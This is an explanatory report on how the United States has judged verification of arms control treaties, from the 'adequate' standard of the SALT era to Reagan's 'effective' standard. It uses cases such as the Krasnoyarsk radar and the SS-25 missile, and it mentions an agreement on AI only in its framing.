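# Adequate and Effective Verification: The Standards the United States Has Set for Arms Control Treaties, and for an Agreement on AI

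## What verifying an arms control agreement involves

Arms control agreements limit or ban particular weapons, and verification is the work of judging whether the other parties are keeping to the terms. Before signing, a government has to decide how much undetected cheating it could accept and still be better off with the agreement than without it. Accepting none would rule out nearly every treaty, because satellites and inspectors can't see everything, while accepting any amount would reduce the treaty to a statement of good intentions. American governments have looked for a standard between these extremes since the 1970s, when they negotiated the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union. They called it "adequate" verification in the 1970s and "effective" verification from the Reagan years onwards. States that wanted to limit the development of artificial intelligence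 by agreement would have to find such a standard too.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting and analysing information about what another state is doing. Verification means judging from that information whether the state is keeping the agreement. Edward Ifft, a former American negotiator, writes that this judgement is made at the political level. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (2014), he divides the task into three questions: whether a state can detect illegal activity, who decides whether an activity is illegal, and how to respond if it is. He considers the first rather technical and the other two largely political.

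Treaties blur the line between monitoring and verification by calling spy satellites "national technical means of verification", although a satellite only monitors. The difference matters in practice because two officials can agree about everything in a photograph and disagree about whether it shows a violation.

### The five parts of a verification regime

In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), Amy Woolf, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, divides a verification regime into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Suppose, for example, that the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) is in force and an American satellite photographs a Russian SS-25 missile on its launcher, parked outside its declared base. The SS-25 is an intercontinental missile with a single warhead, carried on a heavy road vehicle.

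Verification starts with treaty language, because a photograph of a launcher is evidence only if a rule makes the launcher's position matter. Article VI of the State Department's *START Treaty* text allowed each side to base road-mobile missile launchers only in "restricted areas" of at most five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. A launcher could leave for routine movements, relocations or dispersals, and a relocation had to end within 25 days. The rule exists to make counting possible. If every launcher has a declared location, one found elsewhere needs an explanation, even though its being there does not add a missile to either side's arsenal. Rules like this take many words to draft, and Ifft counts 124 definitions in START. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, by contrast, capped deployed warheads but contained no agreed definition of which warheads counted, so neither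 side could have checked the other's figure.

Monitoring produced the photograph. The United States gets most of its information about Russian missiles from national technical means: its own satellites, radars and electronic listening posts, working from outside Russian territory. It would run them with or without a treaty. START gave them some protection, since each side promised not to interfere with the other's systems or to use concealment that impeded verification. The promise did not cover camouflage at missile bases or in the wider areas where mobile launchers deployed, which bears on the example. According to the Congressional Research Service, American systems also could not watch Soviet missile factories continuously before START, and they had trouble telling vehicles carrying treaty-limited missiles from other vehicles.

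On-site inspection fills some of these gaps. It includes visits by inspection teams, staffed observation posts outside selected facilities and sensors that stay in place, all of which require rights granted by a treaty. START provided for 12 types of inspection. One quota allowed 15 visits a year to check declared numbers at bases or to look into suspect sites, and another allowed ten a year to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to it. American monitors at a permanent post at the Votkinsk plant also counted mobile missiles as they left the factory. Each missile had a serial number in a shared database, so inspectors who later found it at a base could check that it belonged there.

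These inspections mostly confirmed what satellites and declarations had already indicated, which makes the declarations more important than they look. After Russia stopped sending the data and notifications required by New START, START's successor, the State Department (2025) reported that it could not provide details of Russia's total numbers of strategic arms, even though American satellites were still flying.

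To determine what happened, analysts have to confirm that the vehicle in the photograph is an SS-25 launcher and then compare the image with other information. Under START, Russia had to announce a relocation at least 24 hours before the launcher left, but it could report an exercise up to 18 hours after the exercise began. A launcher photographed in a forest in the morning might therefore be on an exercise that Russia would properly announce that evening. A second photograph showing it in the same place two months later would rule out relocation. More data does not always settle the matter, since a new report may be unreliable or contradict earlier ones.

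Someone then has to decide whether the launcher's position breaks the treaty. The Congressional Research Service calls this step, evaluation, "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", and a real case similar to the example supports this view. Russia based some SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas at two bases while those areas were under construction. American officials concluded in the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) that keeping launchers there for long periods violated Article VI of START, but that Russia was within the treaty's overall limits on missiles and warheads.

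Five years later, when the Senate was considering New START, Russia's compliance record had become part of the debate over the new treaty. *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010) reported that Assistant Secretary of State Rose Gottemoeller said neither side had ever accused the other of violating START's provisions. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the 2005 finding. More broadly, she argued that cheating implies an intent to undermine a treaty, and that Russia had no history of cheating on START's central obligations. Both assessments came from the State Department, and much of the difference between them is in what each official thought worth calling a violation.

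Resolution, the last part, is the choice of what to do about a finding. A government can raise the matter through diplomats or in the joint commission most of these treaties set up for disputes, change its own forces to offset the other side's gains, or, in the extreme, leave the treaty. In the SS-25 case, the two governments made a temporary arrangement that let American inspectors carry out checks they had not been able to do before. Russia later moved the launchers away from those bases, and the United States closed the issue. Other disputes have gone much worse. Ifft thinks the response to violations has probably been the weakest aspect of verification regimes, and he cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

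### Why some cheating can always escape notice

No treaty is "100% verifiable", in the words of the Congressional Research Service. Part of the difficulty is logical, since no number of photographs can prove that no forbidden object exists. Ifft recalls how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though inspectors had unlimited access and Scuds are large. Nuclear warheads are far smaller and easier to hide. Mobile missiles fall somewhere between the two. A satellite can photograph a launcher beside a road, but not a missile inside an undeclared warehouse.

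START's negotiators wrote rules for tracking each mobile missile from the factory gate to its destruction, but these would not have stopped a determined Soviet effort to build and hide some extras. The negotiators also tried to limit what a cheater could gain by allowing each side no more than 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers and 110 spare launchers. These caps reduced the danger of breakout, a rapid move beyond the treaty's limits using weapons held in reserve.

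Analysts assessing a treaty mainly ask whether the other side could commit a militarily significant violation, one large enough to threaten its partner's security, and hide it until the partner could no longer respond. Their assessment depends heavily on what they assume about the other side's motives. In the 1970s and 1980s, many Americans expected the Soviet Union to look for ways around its treaties and worked out elaborate scenarios for how it might do so. Anyone who assumes that the other side wanted the reductions anyway will worry less about the same gaps in the evidence.

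A second purpose of verification is to deter states from cheating. A government considering a violation weighs the advantage it would gain against the expense and the consequences of discovery. Hiding a missile force requires new or altered buildings, which cost money. It can also reduce the force's military value, because commanders may have less confidence in weapons they have to conceal.

Random inspection adds to a cheating state's risk of being caught. In an invented example, a state keeps one illegal launcher at one of its 30 declared bases, and inspectors pick 15 at random each year. They have an even chance of visiting the right base in the first year and a three-in-four chance within two years. Keeping the launcher away from all declared bases would avoid these inspections, but then the state must guard and maintain the launcher in secret, and bringing it in for repair exposes it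 to a serial number check.

This is why the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) describes such tools as meant to "detect and deter" non-compliance. Detection deters only if a would-be violator expects consequences for being caught. The State Department said in 2005 that there would be little point in trying to detect violations without pressure on violators or measures to counter the threat.

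### The main agreements

The treaties between Washington and Moscow at first relied on satellites and other national technical means, and later added data exchanges, inspections and continuous monitoring. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces this growth and notes that it was not linear. The table gives the year each treaty was signed.

| Agreement | What it limited | Main means of verification |
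|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines | National technical means |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Missile defences: two sites each, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site | National technical means |
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 strategic missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250, with lower ceilings for multiple-warhead missiles | National technical means, with a simple shared database and partial limits on encrypting missile-test data |
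| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | National technical means, data exchanges and the first extensive on-site inspections on US and Soviet territory |
| START (1991) | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | National technical means, data exchanges, open missile-test data and 12 types of inspection |
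| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012 | None of its own; the parties relied on START's measures |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, with ceilings on launchers | National technical means, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year |

The Senate never consented to SALT II, though both governments said they would observe its limits as long as the other did. New START limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed launchers each and 800 in total, and Kristensen's *New START Data* compares those limits with the two countries' actual forces. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving them without a shared limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) observed in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*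 (2026) reports that in late September the Kremlin was still saying talks on a replacement should already have begun.

An American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting consent, which means 67 votes when all 100 senators vote. Thirty-four senators can therefore defeat a treaty if they judge its verification too weak. Kimball (2010) described Senator Jon Kyl questioning whether New START provided enough verification. When an administration chooses a verification standard, it defines what it has to prove to the Senate.

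## The case for adequate verification in the SALT years

From 1946 to 1970, American negotiators insisted that an arms agreement with the Soviet Union had to include some form of on-site inspection. Soviet negotiators usually replied that inspection was an excuse for espionage. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977) describes how Washington gradually dropped the demand. As early as 1965, some American arms control specialists argued that the United States could adequately verify limits on missile launchers without on-site inspection. In October 1967 Paul Warnke, then an assistant secretary of defense, publicly suggested that the United States could rely on "our own unilateral capability". Official policy still called for inspections until 1970, when Moscow refused to consider them any further.

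The Nixon administration therefore had only satellites, radars and listening posts to point to when it defended the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, telling a White House briefing in June 1972 that "verifiable provisions and criteria" reinforced the limits. His example was the rule against significantly enlarging missile silos, which a satellite could check. In Perry's view, the Americans assumed that the Soviet Union could not hide an expansion of its forces long enough, or well enough, to threaten the strategic balance. Under President Carter, officials wrote much the same assumption into a standard.

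### What "adequate" meant

By 1978 Warnke was running the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and leading the SALT II negotiations. In February he sent the Senate a report on verification, as a 1977 law required. The public version is in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). He judged the expected treaty "adequately verifiable by existing national technical means". The agency admitted that some cheating might go unnoticed, but argued that such cheating would not alter the strategic balance, and that the United States would discover anything large enough to do so in time to respond. Officials applying this standard had to judge how large a violation would matter, how likely the United States was to detect it, and whether there would be time to act.

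The size of violation the United States could tolerate depended partly on its own weapons plans. The agency thought undetected cheating would leave the balance unchanged "in view of U.S. programs". If Congress had cancelled the new submarines and missiles in those programs, the United States might not have been able to tolerate as large a hidden Soviet force.

The agency wanted "high confidence" of detection. It classed a chance of slightly less than 50 per cent as low confidence, but argued that the same odds would probably look like "high risk" to a Soviet planner, who could not be sure how good American monitoring was. This is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with the agency's assurance that it did not rely on Soviet intentions, because it depends on Soviet planners being cautious, which satellites could not verify.

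Time to respond was useful only if the United States had the means to respond. The agency cited American industry, weapons research and existing nuclear forces as those means. A country without them could learn of a violation years in advance and still be unable to offset it.

The agency also compared the treaty with having no treaty. It expected that without limits the Soviet Union would build more weapons and the United States would match them, probably with no gain in security. On this reasoning, a provision could be hard to verify and still be worth having. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had made a similar point in November 1977, when he told the Foreign Relations Committee that senators might have to weigh a treaty with some unverifiable elements against no treaty. But Senator John Glenn of Ohio told Vance that the treaty would not be worth the paper it was written on unless the United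 States had some way of checking compliance.

In public, Carter sometimes left out the word "adequately". He described SALT II to a group of editors in May 1979 as a "verifiable treaty", in remarks that appear in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. That was a stronger promise than his officials had made in writing.

### Why defenders would tolerate small violations

Thomas Milburn, a psychologist at Ohio State University, and his research associate Kenneth Watman gave a fuller account of the reasoning from outside the government. Their paper, written for a mock Senate hearing on SALT II that an arms control seminar staged in Ohio in June 1979, appeared in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979). They argued that verification has no value apart from the treaty it protects. No court could compel the Soviet Union to answer a charge, so the United States would gain little by proving a trivial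 breach. It needed verification to secure the benefits of both sides' compliance, "not to win technical, legal points".

Milburn and Watman called verification adequate if the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter Soviet leaders from a significant violation. The government's test was slightly different, because Warnke's agency mainly asked whether the United States could detect a large violation and respond to it. Deterrence can work with less certain detection, but the Heritage Foundation doubted that Moscow had much of a penalty to fear, because an administration that had worked hard for a treaty would be reluctant to abandon it over violations it could call minor.

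Milburn and Watman also accepted a lower standard of proof, because they were not preparing a court case. The United States could raise a suspicion with Moscow well before it had evidence beyond reasonable doubt. The Soviet reply would itself be evidence, weakening the suspicion if it was frank and strengthening it if it was evasive.

Supporters of adequate verification used a rough estimate to justify tolerating small breaches. To be conservative, they assumed that the Soviet Union could secretly deploy 100 intercontinental missiles of an existing type. SALT II would have allowed each side 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, so the hidden missiles would have added about 4 per cent. The increase in warheads could have been larger. If the missiles were SS-19s, with six warheads each, they would have carried 600. The 820 land-based missiles with multiple warheads that the treaty permitted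 could have carried about 6,000, assuming that 308 were SS-18s with ten each and the rest were SS-19s. A tenth more warheads on land is harder to dismiss than 4 per cent more launchers, but the United States could still have retaliated from submarines.

Defenders of the treaty thought the United States would detect anything much bigger. Milburn and Watman estimated that a major weapon took ten years or more to go from research to deployment. A new missile needed ten to thirty test flights from known sites, and Soviet yards built missile submarines, which were more than 300 feet long, in the open. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman from Wisconsin, argued in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (Scientific American, 1979) that American surveillance was ample to detect any Soviet attempt to gain a significant military advantage by violating the treaty. Like Warnke, he limited his claim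 to violations that brought such an advantage.

### The Milburn and Watman calculation

Milburn and Watman also put the argument into numbers. They divided a secret programme for a new weapon into research, development, testing, production and deployment. The United States could see little of the research, but they rated its ability to detect the other four stages as fair to excellent. As a deliberately pessimistic assumption, they gave each of those stages only a 0.5 chance of detection. The programme stays secret only if it escapes all four times:

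0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

The United States would therefore catch about 94 per cent of such programmes, even with only a 0.5 chance of detection at each stage. With a 0.8 chance at each stage, the chance of escape would fall to 0.2⁴, or less than 0.2 per cent.

The multiplication is valid only if the stages are independent, meaning that escaping detection at one stage does not make escape at the next more likely. A competent cheat would try to make the stages dependent. If Soviet engineers had a single method of concealment that was equally likely to work at every stage or at none, the chance of escape would be 0.5, eight times the published figure. In an intermediate case, a programme might have a 0.5 chance of escaping at the first stage and, if it did, a 0.8 chance at each of the three later ones. Its overall chance of escape would be 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 0.26.

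A shared weakness of this kind was a real possibility in 1979. In *The Battle Over Verification*, a newspaper debate, Bennett and Kupperman (1979) took opposite sides on SALT II. Charles Kupperman, of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group critical of the treaty, pointed out that the Soviet Union had acquired the technical manual for the KH-11, an advanced American photographic satellite. He argued that Moscow now knew what American satellites could see on each pass. That knowledge would help a cheating state avoid detection at the factory, on the road and at the missile base.

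The best answer to Kupperman is that the United States did not depend on cameras alone. Milburn and Watman stressed that infrared sensors, radars and intercepted radio signals made up for one another's weaknesses, so a shed that hid a missile from a camera would not hide its test flight from a radar. The true chance of escaping detection was probably between their figure and 0.5, but nobody could calculate it from an assumed detection rate.

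Even if the stages are independent, detection may come too late. On the same assumptions, one programme in eight would reach deployment undetected, and half of those would be detected only at that stage. Perry doubted that discovery so late would help much, since a partly deployed weapon might already serve for deterrence or coercion. The calculation also covers only new weapons. A government that secretly builds more of an existing missile can skip development and testing, which leaves two chances to catch it and a 0.25 probability of escape. This may be why Milburn and Watman allowed for 100 hidden missiles of an old type while dismissing the danger from new ones.

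### How the standard shaped the treaties

Because negotiators had to rely on satellites to check compliance, they limited launchers, which are harder to hide than missiles or warheads. SALT I also allowed each side to enlarge its silos by no more than 10 to 15 per cent, but it contained no agreed definition of a "heavy" missile. Within a few years, as *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) recounts, the Soviet Union replaced its SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had about 100. American intelligence did not find that the silos had grown beyond the limit. This showed the drawback of the approach, because the United States could verify the limit on silos but was worried about the size of the missiles inside them. The SS-19 broke only an American interpretation of SALT I, whereas the Reagan administration later accused Moscow of breaking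 its agreements outright.

SALT II went further by setting separate limits on missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone, so the negotiators wrote counting rules. Jones (1979), in *SALT II and U.S. Strategic Safeguards*, states them as "once tested MIRVed, all counted MIRVed" and "look alike, count alike". If the Soviet Union had ever tested a missile type with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Every launcher that looked like one built for such missiles also counted as a MIRV launcher. Analysts could then total the multiple-warhead missiles by counting silos. The total might be too high, but any error would count against the side that had built the ambiguous weapon.

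The negotiators relied on flight tests to count the warheads on each missile. In 1977 Glenn had pointed out to Vance that the Soviet Union could build a missile that carried 50 or 75 small warheads and release only four or five in a test, and American observers would not know about the rest. Vance replied that using a weapon in a form nobody had tested would be a terribly big risk. SALT II partly addressed the problem by counting simulated releases. Paul Bennett, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, explained that if the part of the missile that aims the warheads went through the motions of releasing one, that counted as a release even if nothing came out. The Soviet Union could still have built the missile Glenn described, but it would have had to rely on a mechanism that had never been tested through its full sequence.

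The negotiators tried to remove ambiguity where two weapons looked too similar. They required visible external differences between various types of aircraft and cruise missile. The SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile that the treaty did not limit, consisted of the first two stages of the intercontinental SS-16 and used an identical launcher. A hidden stock of third stages could therefore have turned SS-20s into SS-16s, so the Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16. The Soviet Union could also easily disguise changes to the Backfire bomber's range, so the United States obtained a limit of 30 new Backfires a year, which was easier to check.

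This approach did not work for cruise missiles. These are small, pilotless weapons that fly like aircraft, and an air force can trust one without testing it near its full range. Milburn and Watman conceded that the United States could not verify the missiles' range or tell from outside whether one carried a nuclear warhead. They thought this tolerable because the Soviet Union was about ten years behind in the technology. Verification could thus be called "adequate" even when the United States could not check some of a treaty's limits, as long as the Soviet Union could not soon take advantage.

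All of this depended on keeping the satellites working. The 1972 agreements banned interference and concealment, as START later did, but exempted existing construction and overhaul practices. Perry noted that many Americans thought the Soviet Union had taken unfair advantage of the exemption. SALT II also barred each side from encrypting telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends back during a test, when doing so impeded verification. The two sides could still disagree about which signals verification needed.

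### The listening posts in Iran

Early in 1979, after the Iranian revolution, the United States lost two posts that had monitored Soviet missile tests. Admiral Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, briefed senators on the damage in April. Senator Jake Garn of Utah concluded that verifying SALT II had become "an impossible task".

The administration answered that adequate verification did not require everything the posts had provided. According to the New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown accepted that recovering all of it would take until 1983 or 1984, but said that recovering enough "to verify adequately" would take about a year. He explained that each new or modified Soviet missile would need about 20 test flights over several years. The United States would judge compliance from the whole series,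 so its remaining systems could miss some flights and part of the data from others. Milburn and Watman similarly separated what military planners wanted to know about Soviet missiles from what a treaty required them to know.

Brown's reply works well for detecting a new missile, since a system that caught only half the flights would still record about ten. Measuring the missile was harder. SALT II allowed each side only one new type of intercontinental missile, and the Mershon Center paper draws the line between new and old at a difference of five per cent in volume or performance. Kupperman argued that without the Iranian posts the United States could hardly measure a booster's power or the weight it could lift. Bennett replied that a radar in the Aleutian Islands could track the falling warheads, allowing analysts to work out the weight, and that satellites could photograph the missile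 itself.

They were partly arguing about how precise the measurement had to be, a question outsiders could not settle without secret data. Brown's estimate implies that for some months the United States would not meet its own standard. He did not think the gap was decisive, because a Soviet test programme would last much longer than a year.

### The Senate debate of 1979

By the summer, the administration's intelligence and military chiefs had endorsed the treaty's verification, with qualifications. In a letter from the CIA (1979) to the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, Turner wrote that his agencies could monitor most provisions well enough to be confident that cheating would not bring Moscow "a substantial strategic advantage". He expected Soviet leaders to decide that cheating on the few others would risk more than it gained. General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs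 of Staff, called the agreement "adequately verifiable" provided that the United States challenged questionable Soviet practices, improved its monitoring and modernised its nuclear forces. The last condition follows from the standard itself, because verification is adequate only if the country can respond in time, and debates about verification therefore soon turn to weapons budgets.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gave its own assessment in October, in *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor* (1979). It found that, under existing Soviet practices, the United States could monitor most numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence. Confidence was between high and moderate for most limits on weapon characteristics, and low for a few provisions. New Soviet practices, including some that the treaty permitted, could reduce that confidence.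 Even so, the committee concluded that the treaty improved American monitoring of the forces it limited, because without the treaty the Soviet Union would be free to conceal as much as it liked.

The committee did not call the treaty adequately verifiable. It explained in a footnote that its ratings described uncertainty in the monitoring and did not indicate how much that uncertainty mattered militarily, so a low rating might apply to a limit of little importance. On 5 October, the White House (1979) declared that the findings justified its own conclusion that the treaty was adequately verifiable. The findings were compatible with that conclusion, but a senator who thought the low-confidence provisions were the important ones could have accepted every finding and still rejected the conclusion. The committee added that the ability to detect violations would matter little without the will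 to pursue them.

Marsh (1979), in *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, reported in July that Barry Goldwater, the committee's Republican vice chairman, had already dropped his doubts about verification after reviewing the committee's 14-volume study. He now thought the treaty adequately verifiable, partly because of what he knew about electronics, but he still intended to vote against it. Glenn had read the same material and remained undecided. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, would support the treaty only if the defence budget grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation.

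Kupperman had argued that a bad agreement was still bad even if the United States could verify all of it. This gave opponents a reason to vote as Goldwater planned to, even if they accepted everything the administration said about satellites. Adequate verification could assure senators that the Soviet Union would keep to the limits, but not that the limits were the right ones. According to the State Department, Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The Senate never voted on whether its verification was good enough.

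## The Reagan administration's case for a stricter standard

In 1979, the Senate Intelligence Committee said that detecting violations would matter little without the will to pursue them. Fred Iklé had made this point almost twenty years earlier. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of discovery would not stop a state from cheating unless the state also feared what would follow. He developed the argument in January 1961, while an analyst at the RAND Corporation, in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?". He later directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was under secretary of defense for policy under Reagan.

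### Iklé's argument

Harold Brown called the reasoning behind adequate verification a "double bind": cheating small enough to hide was not worth the political risk, and the United States could respond in time to anything larger. Iklé had already asked whether a democracy would respond.

Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé considered the possible penalties for a violation and found most of them weak. International condemnation would soon fade. Economic sanctions would worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and the injured state might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. Iklé divided military responses into those that restored the balance that had existed before the agreement and those that went further and left the violator worse off. He doubted that just restoring the balance would deter anyone.

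Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that cheating is worth G to a state that gets away with it, and that a victim who responds can cancel the gain and inflict a further loss, L. If d is the chance of detection and r the chance that the victim responds after detecting the breach, the expected value of cheating is:

(1 − dr)G − drL

Milburn and Watman calculated a d of 0.94 for a new Soviet weapon. At that value, if the victim always responds, the cheat can expect a net loss once L exceeds about 6 per cent of G. If the victim responds only one time in five, L has to be more than four times G. If the victim only ever restores the old balance, a situation Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even", L is zero and the cheat can't expect to lose, however good the satellites are.

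He concluded that a state wanting to deter violations had to show in advance that it would spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, but he was pessimistic about whether democracies would do so. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, restated the reasons for such pessimism in a 1983 article. William Clark, the national security adviser, recommended the article to Reagan that October, and the copy in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983) is stamped to show that the president saw it. Wallop wrote that politicians who have staked their reputations on an agreement do not want to announce that it has failed. Announcing a violation also obliges them to propose an expensive remedy. They can usually tell themselves that ongoing negotiations make it a bad time to accuse the other side, and their allies often encourage this view.

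Robin Ranger of the Heritage Foundation gives an example in *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (1987). In Ranger's account, an Italian heavy cruiser put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar in 1936 after an explosion on board. British officials measured it, in effect carrying out a perfect on-site inspection, and found it at least 10 per cent over the 10,000-ton limit in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. The committee responsible considered a protest, but Britain did nothing because it was trying to improve relations with Italy and bring it into a new naval treaty.

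### From "adequate" to "effective"

The word "effective" was in use before Reagan took office. Allan Krass's *The politics of verification* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1985) traces it to the House of Representatives, which proposed it for the 1977 law on verification. The Senate preferred "adequate" because it thought the word less ambiguous. But "adequate" sounded grudging. During the SALT II hearings, a senator asked Brown whether his wife would be happy to hear that he was "adequately faithful" to her. Brown answered that it would depend on "the alternative offered". That accurately described his position on the treaty, but it was unlikely to persuade a sceptic.

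The Reagan administration adopted "effective" as its official standard. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained that negotiators would no longer confine themselves to what satellites could count. They would first decide which limits mattered strategically and then work out how to verify them. Rostow kept the old requirement that the United States detect real threats in time, but he also wanted treaties that produced fewer ambiguous situations. Iklé had taken a similar position as agency director in 1976, when, according to Perry, he said that the United States would not settle for ambiguities in future agreements.

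Under the SALT-era standard, officials had asked whether a breach was large enough to matter. In practice, the new standard meant trying to detect smaller breaches, responding to them politically and demanding on-site inspection. Reagan set out the attitude behind it in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which he signed early in 1987. "Strict compliance with all provisions of arms control agreements is fundamental," he wrote, quoting one of his earlier statements.

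The administration had a good military reason to care about smaller breaches. In 1982 Reagan proposed cutting each side to 5,000 warheads on no more than 850 long-range missiles. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, pointed out that as forces shrink, a cheat needs fewer extra weapons to upset the balance. The 100 hidden missiles that SALT II's supporters had been willing to assume came to about 4 per cent of that treaty's ceiling. Under Reagan's proposal, 100 missiles with six warheads each would have equalled about 12 per cent of both the missile and warhead limits. Brown could have accepted this without giving up his own standard, since 100 missiles would then have been militarily significant. But any administration that wanted deep cuts needed better monitoring than Carter's had.

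The administration's political response began with public accusations of Soviet noncompliance, in reports it sent at the request of Congress in January 1984, February 1985 and December 1985. In the last of these, Reagan wrote that "there is a pattern of Soviet noncompliance", covering agreements on missiles, missile defence, nuclear testing, and biological and chemical weapons. The findings varied in certainty. Directive 260 called some Soviet activities violations, others "likely" or "probable" violations, and still others ambiguous. Some findings had little military significance. For instance, Reagan found that the Soviet Union had broken a political commitment in 1981 by leaving required information out of its notice of a military exercise. That omission would not have worried anyone applying the SALT-era standard.

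On-site inspection was the most visible change. In *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Dewey (1987) described "effective" verification as an emphasis on inspection. He argued that satellites rarely provide the categorical proof analysts want before calling something a violation, and that inspectors could follow up on suspicious satellite evidence. He was less confident that inspectors could find secret factories, because missile plants don't have to be large and the Soviet Union had plenty of room to hide them.

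Thomas Halsted, a former official of the arms control agency, thought inspection might even reduce confidence. In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* (1988), he asked whether Washington would feel reassured if inspectors visited a suspect site and found nothing, or would conclude that the Russians had moved the evidence. This worry is fair for visits to suspect sites, but it applies less to routine counting at declared bases, where inspectors compare what they see with a figure the other side has already supplied.

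### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The administration's best example in arguing for a stricter standard was a radar. The 1972 ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A radar there can warn of an attack but has little other use, whereas one deep inside the country and pointed across it could also help guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. The treaty restricted radars in this way because it banned nationwide missile defences, and large radars were the part of such a defence that took longest to build.

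In 1983 the United States found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to Dewey, it stood about 465 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced inwards across more than 2,200 miles of Soviet territory. It had gone undetected for about 18 months because American intelligence was not looking there. Reagan found that the radar's siting, orientation and capability all broke the treaty. He added that the radar and other Soviet activities together suggested that Moscow "may be preparing an ABM defense of its national territory".

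Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Few Americans believed them, and both houses of Congress voted almost unanimously to call the radar a violation. In September 1987 the Soviet government let three American congressmen inspect the site, and in October Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to construction. Ranger complained that month after month the United States had done nothing except tell Moscow that it was violating the treaty. He wanted an ultimatum that the United States would end the ABM Treaty unless the Soviet Union dismantled the radar within a year.

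In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar, and its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) attribute this to more than six years of steady American pressure, though they acknowledge that an earlier Soviet leadership might have held out longer.

The case strongly supports Iklé's argument. When the two governments signed the treaty, American officials thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to build an illegal early-warning radar because satellites would almost certainly see it. The Soviet Union built one anyway. Koch and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders expected the radar to be detected but also expected a response they could tolerate.

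The radar is weaker support for a stricter standard of detection. American intelligence found it without inspectors and years before anyone could have used it. One unfinished radar could not defend a country, and the United States would have had time to build new weapons if the Soviet Union had gone on to add more radars. Verification had worked by the test that Warnke's agency set in 1978, although it had not deterred the breach.

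### The SS-25 missile

SALT II allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. Any other new missile had to be a modernised version of an old one, within 5 per cent of its length, diameter, launch weight and throw-weight (the weight a missile can send towards its target). On a single-warhead missile, the warhead also had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. Without this rule, a state could have built a single-warhead missile with room for several warheads and added the others later.

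By 1983 the Soviet Union was testing two missiles that looked new. Wallop wrote that one of them, then known in the West as the PL-5 and later as the SS-25, differed from any comparable Soviet missile by more than two metres in length and more than 200 per cent in throw-weight. Senator Joseph Biden of Delaware pointed out that, under the treaty, such differences did not count as violations until a missile's twelfth test, and this one had been tested only three times. Wallop granted the technical point but observed that further tests would not change the missile's characteristics.

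The Soviet Union named the SS-24 missile as its one new type. It maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, an old single-warhead missile, and that the Americans had the SS-13's measurements wrong. The administration rejected this and declared the SS-25 an illegal second type. Directive 260 described the one-new-type rule the Soviet Union had broken as a central provision of the treaty, which supporters had often cited as a reason to approve it.

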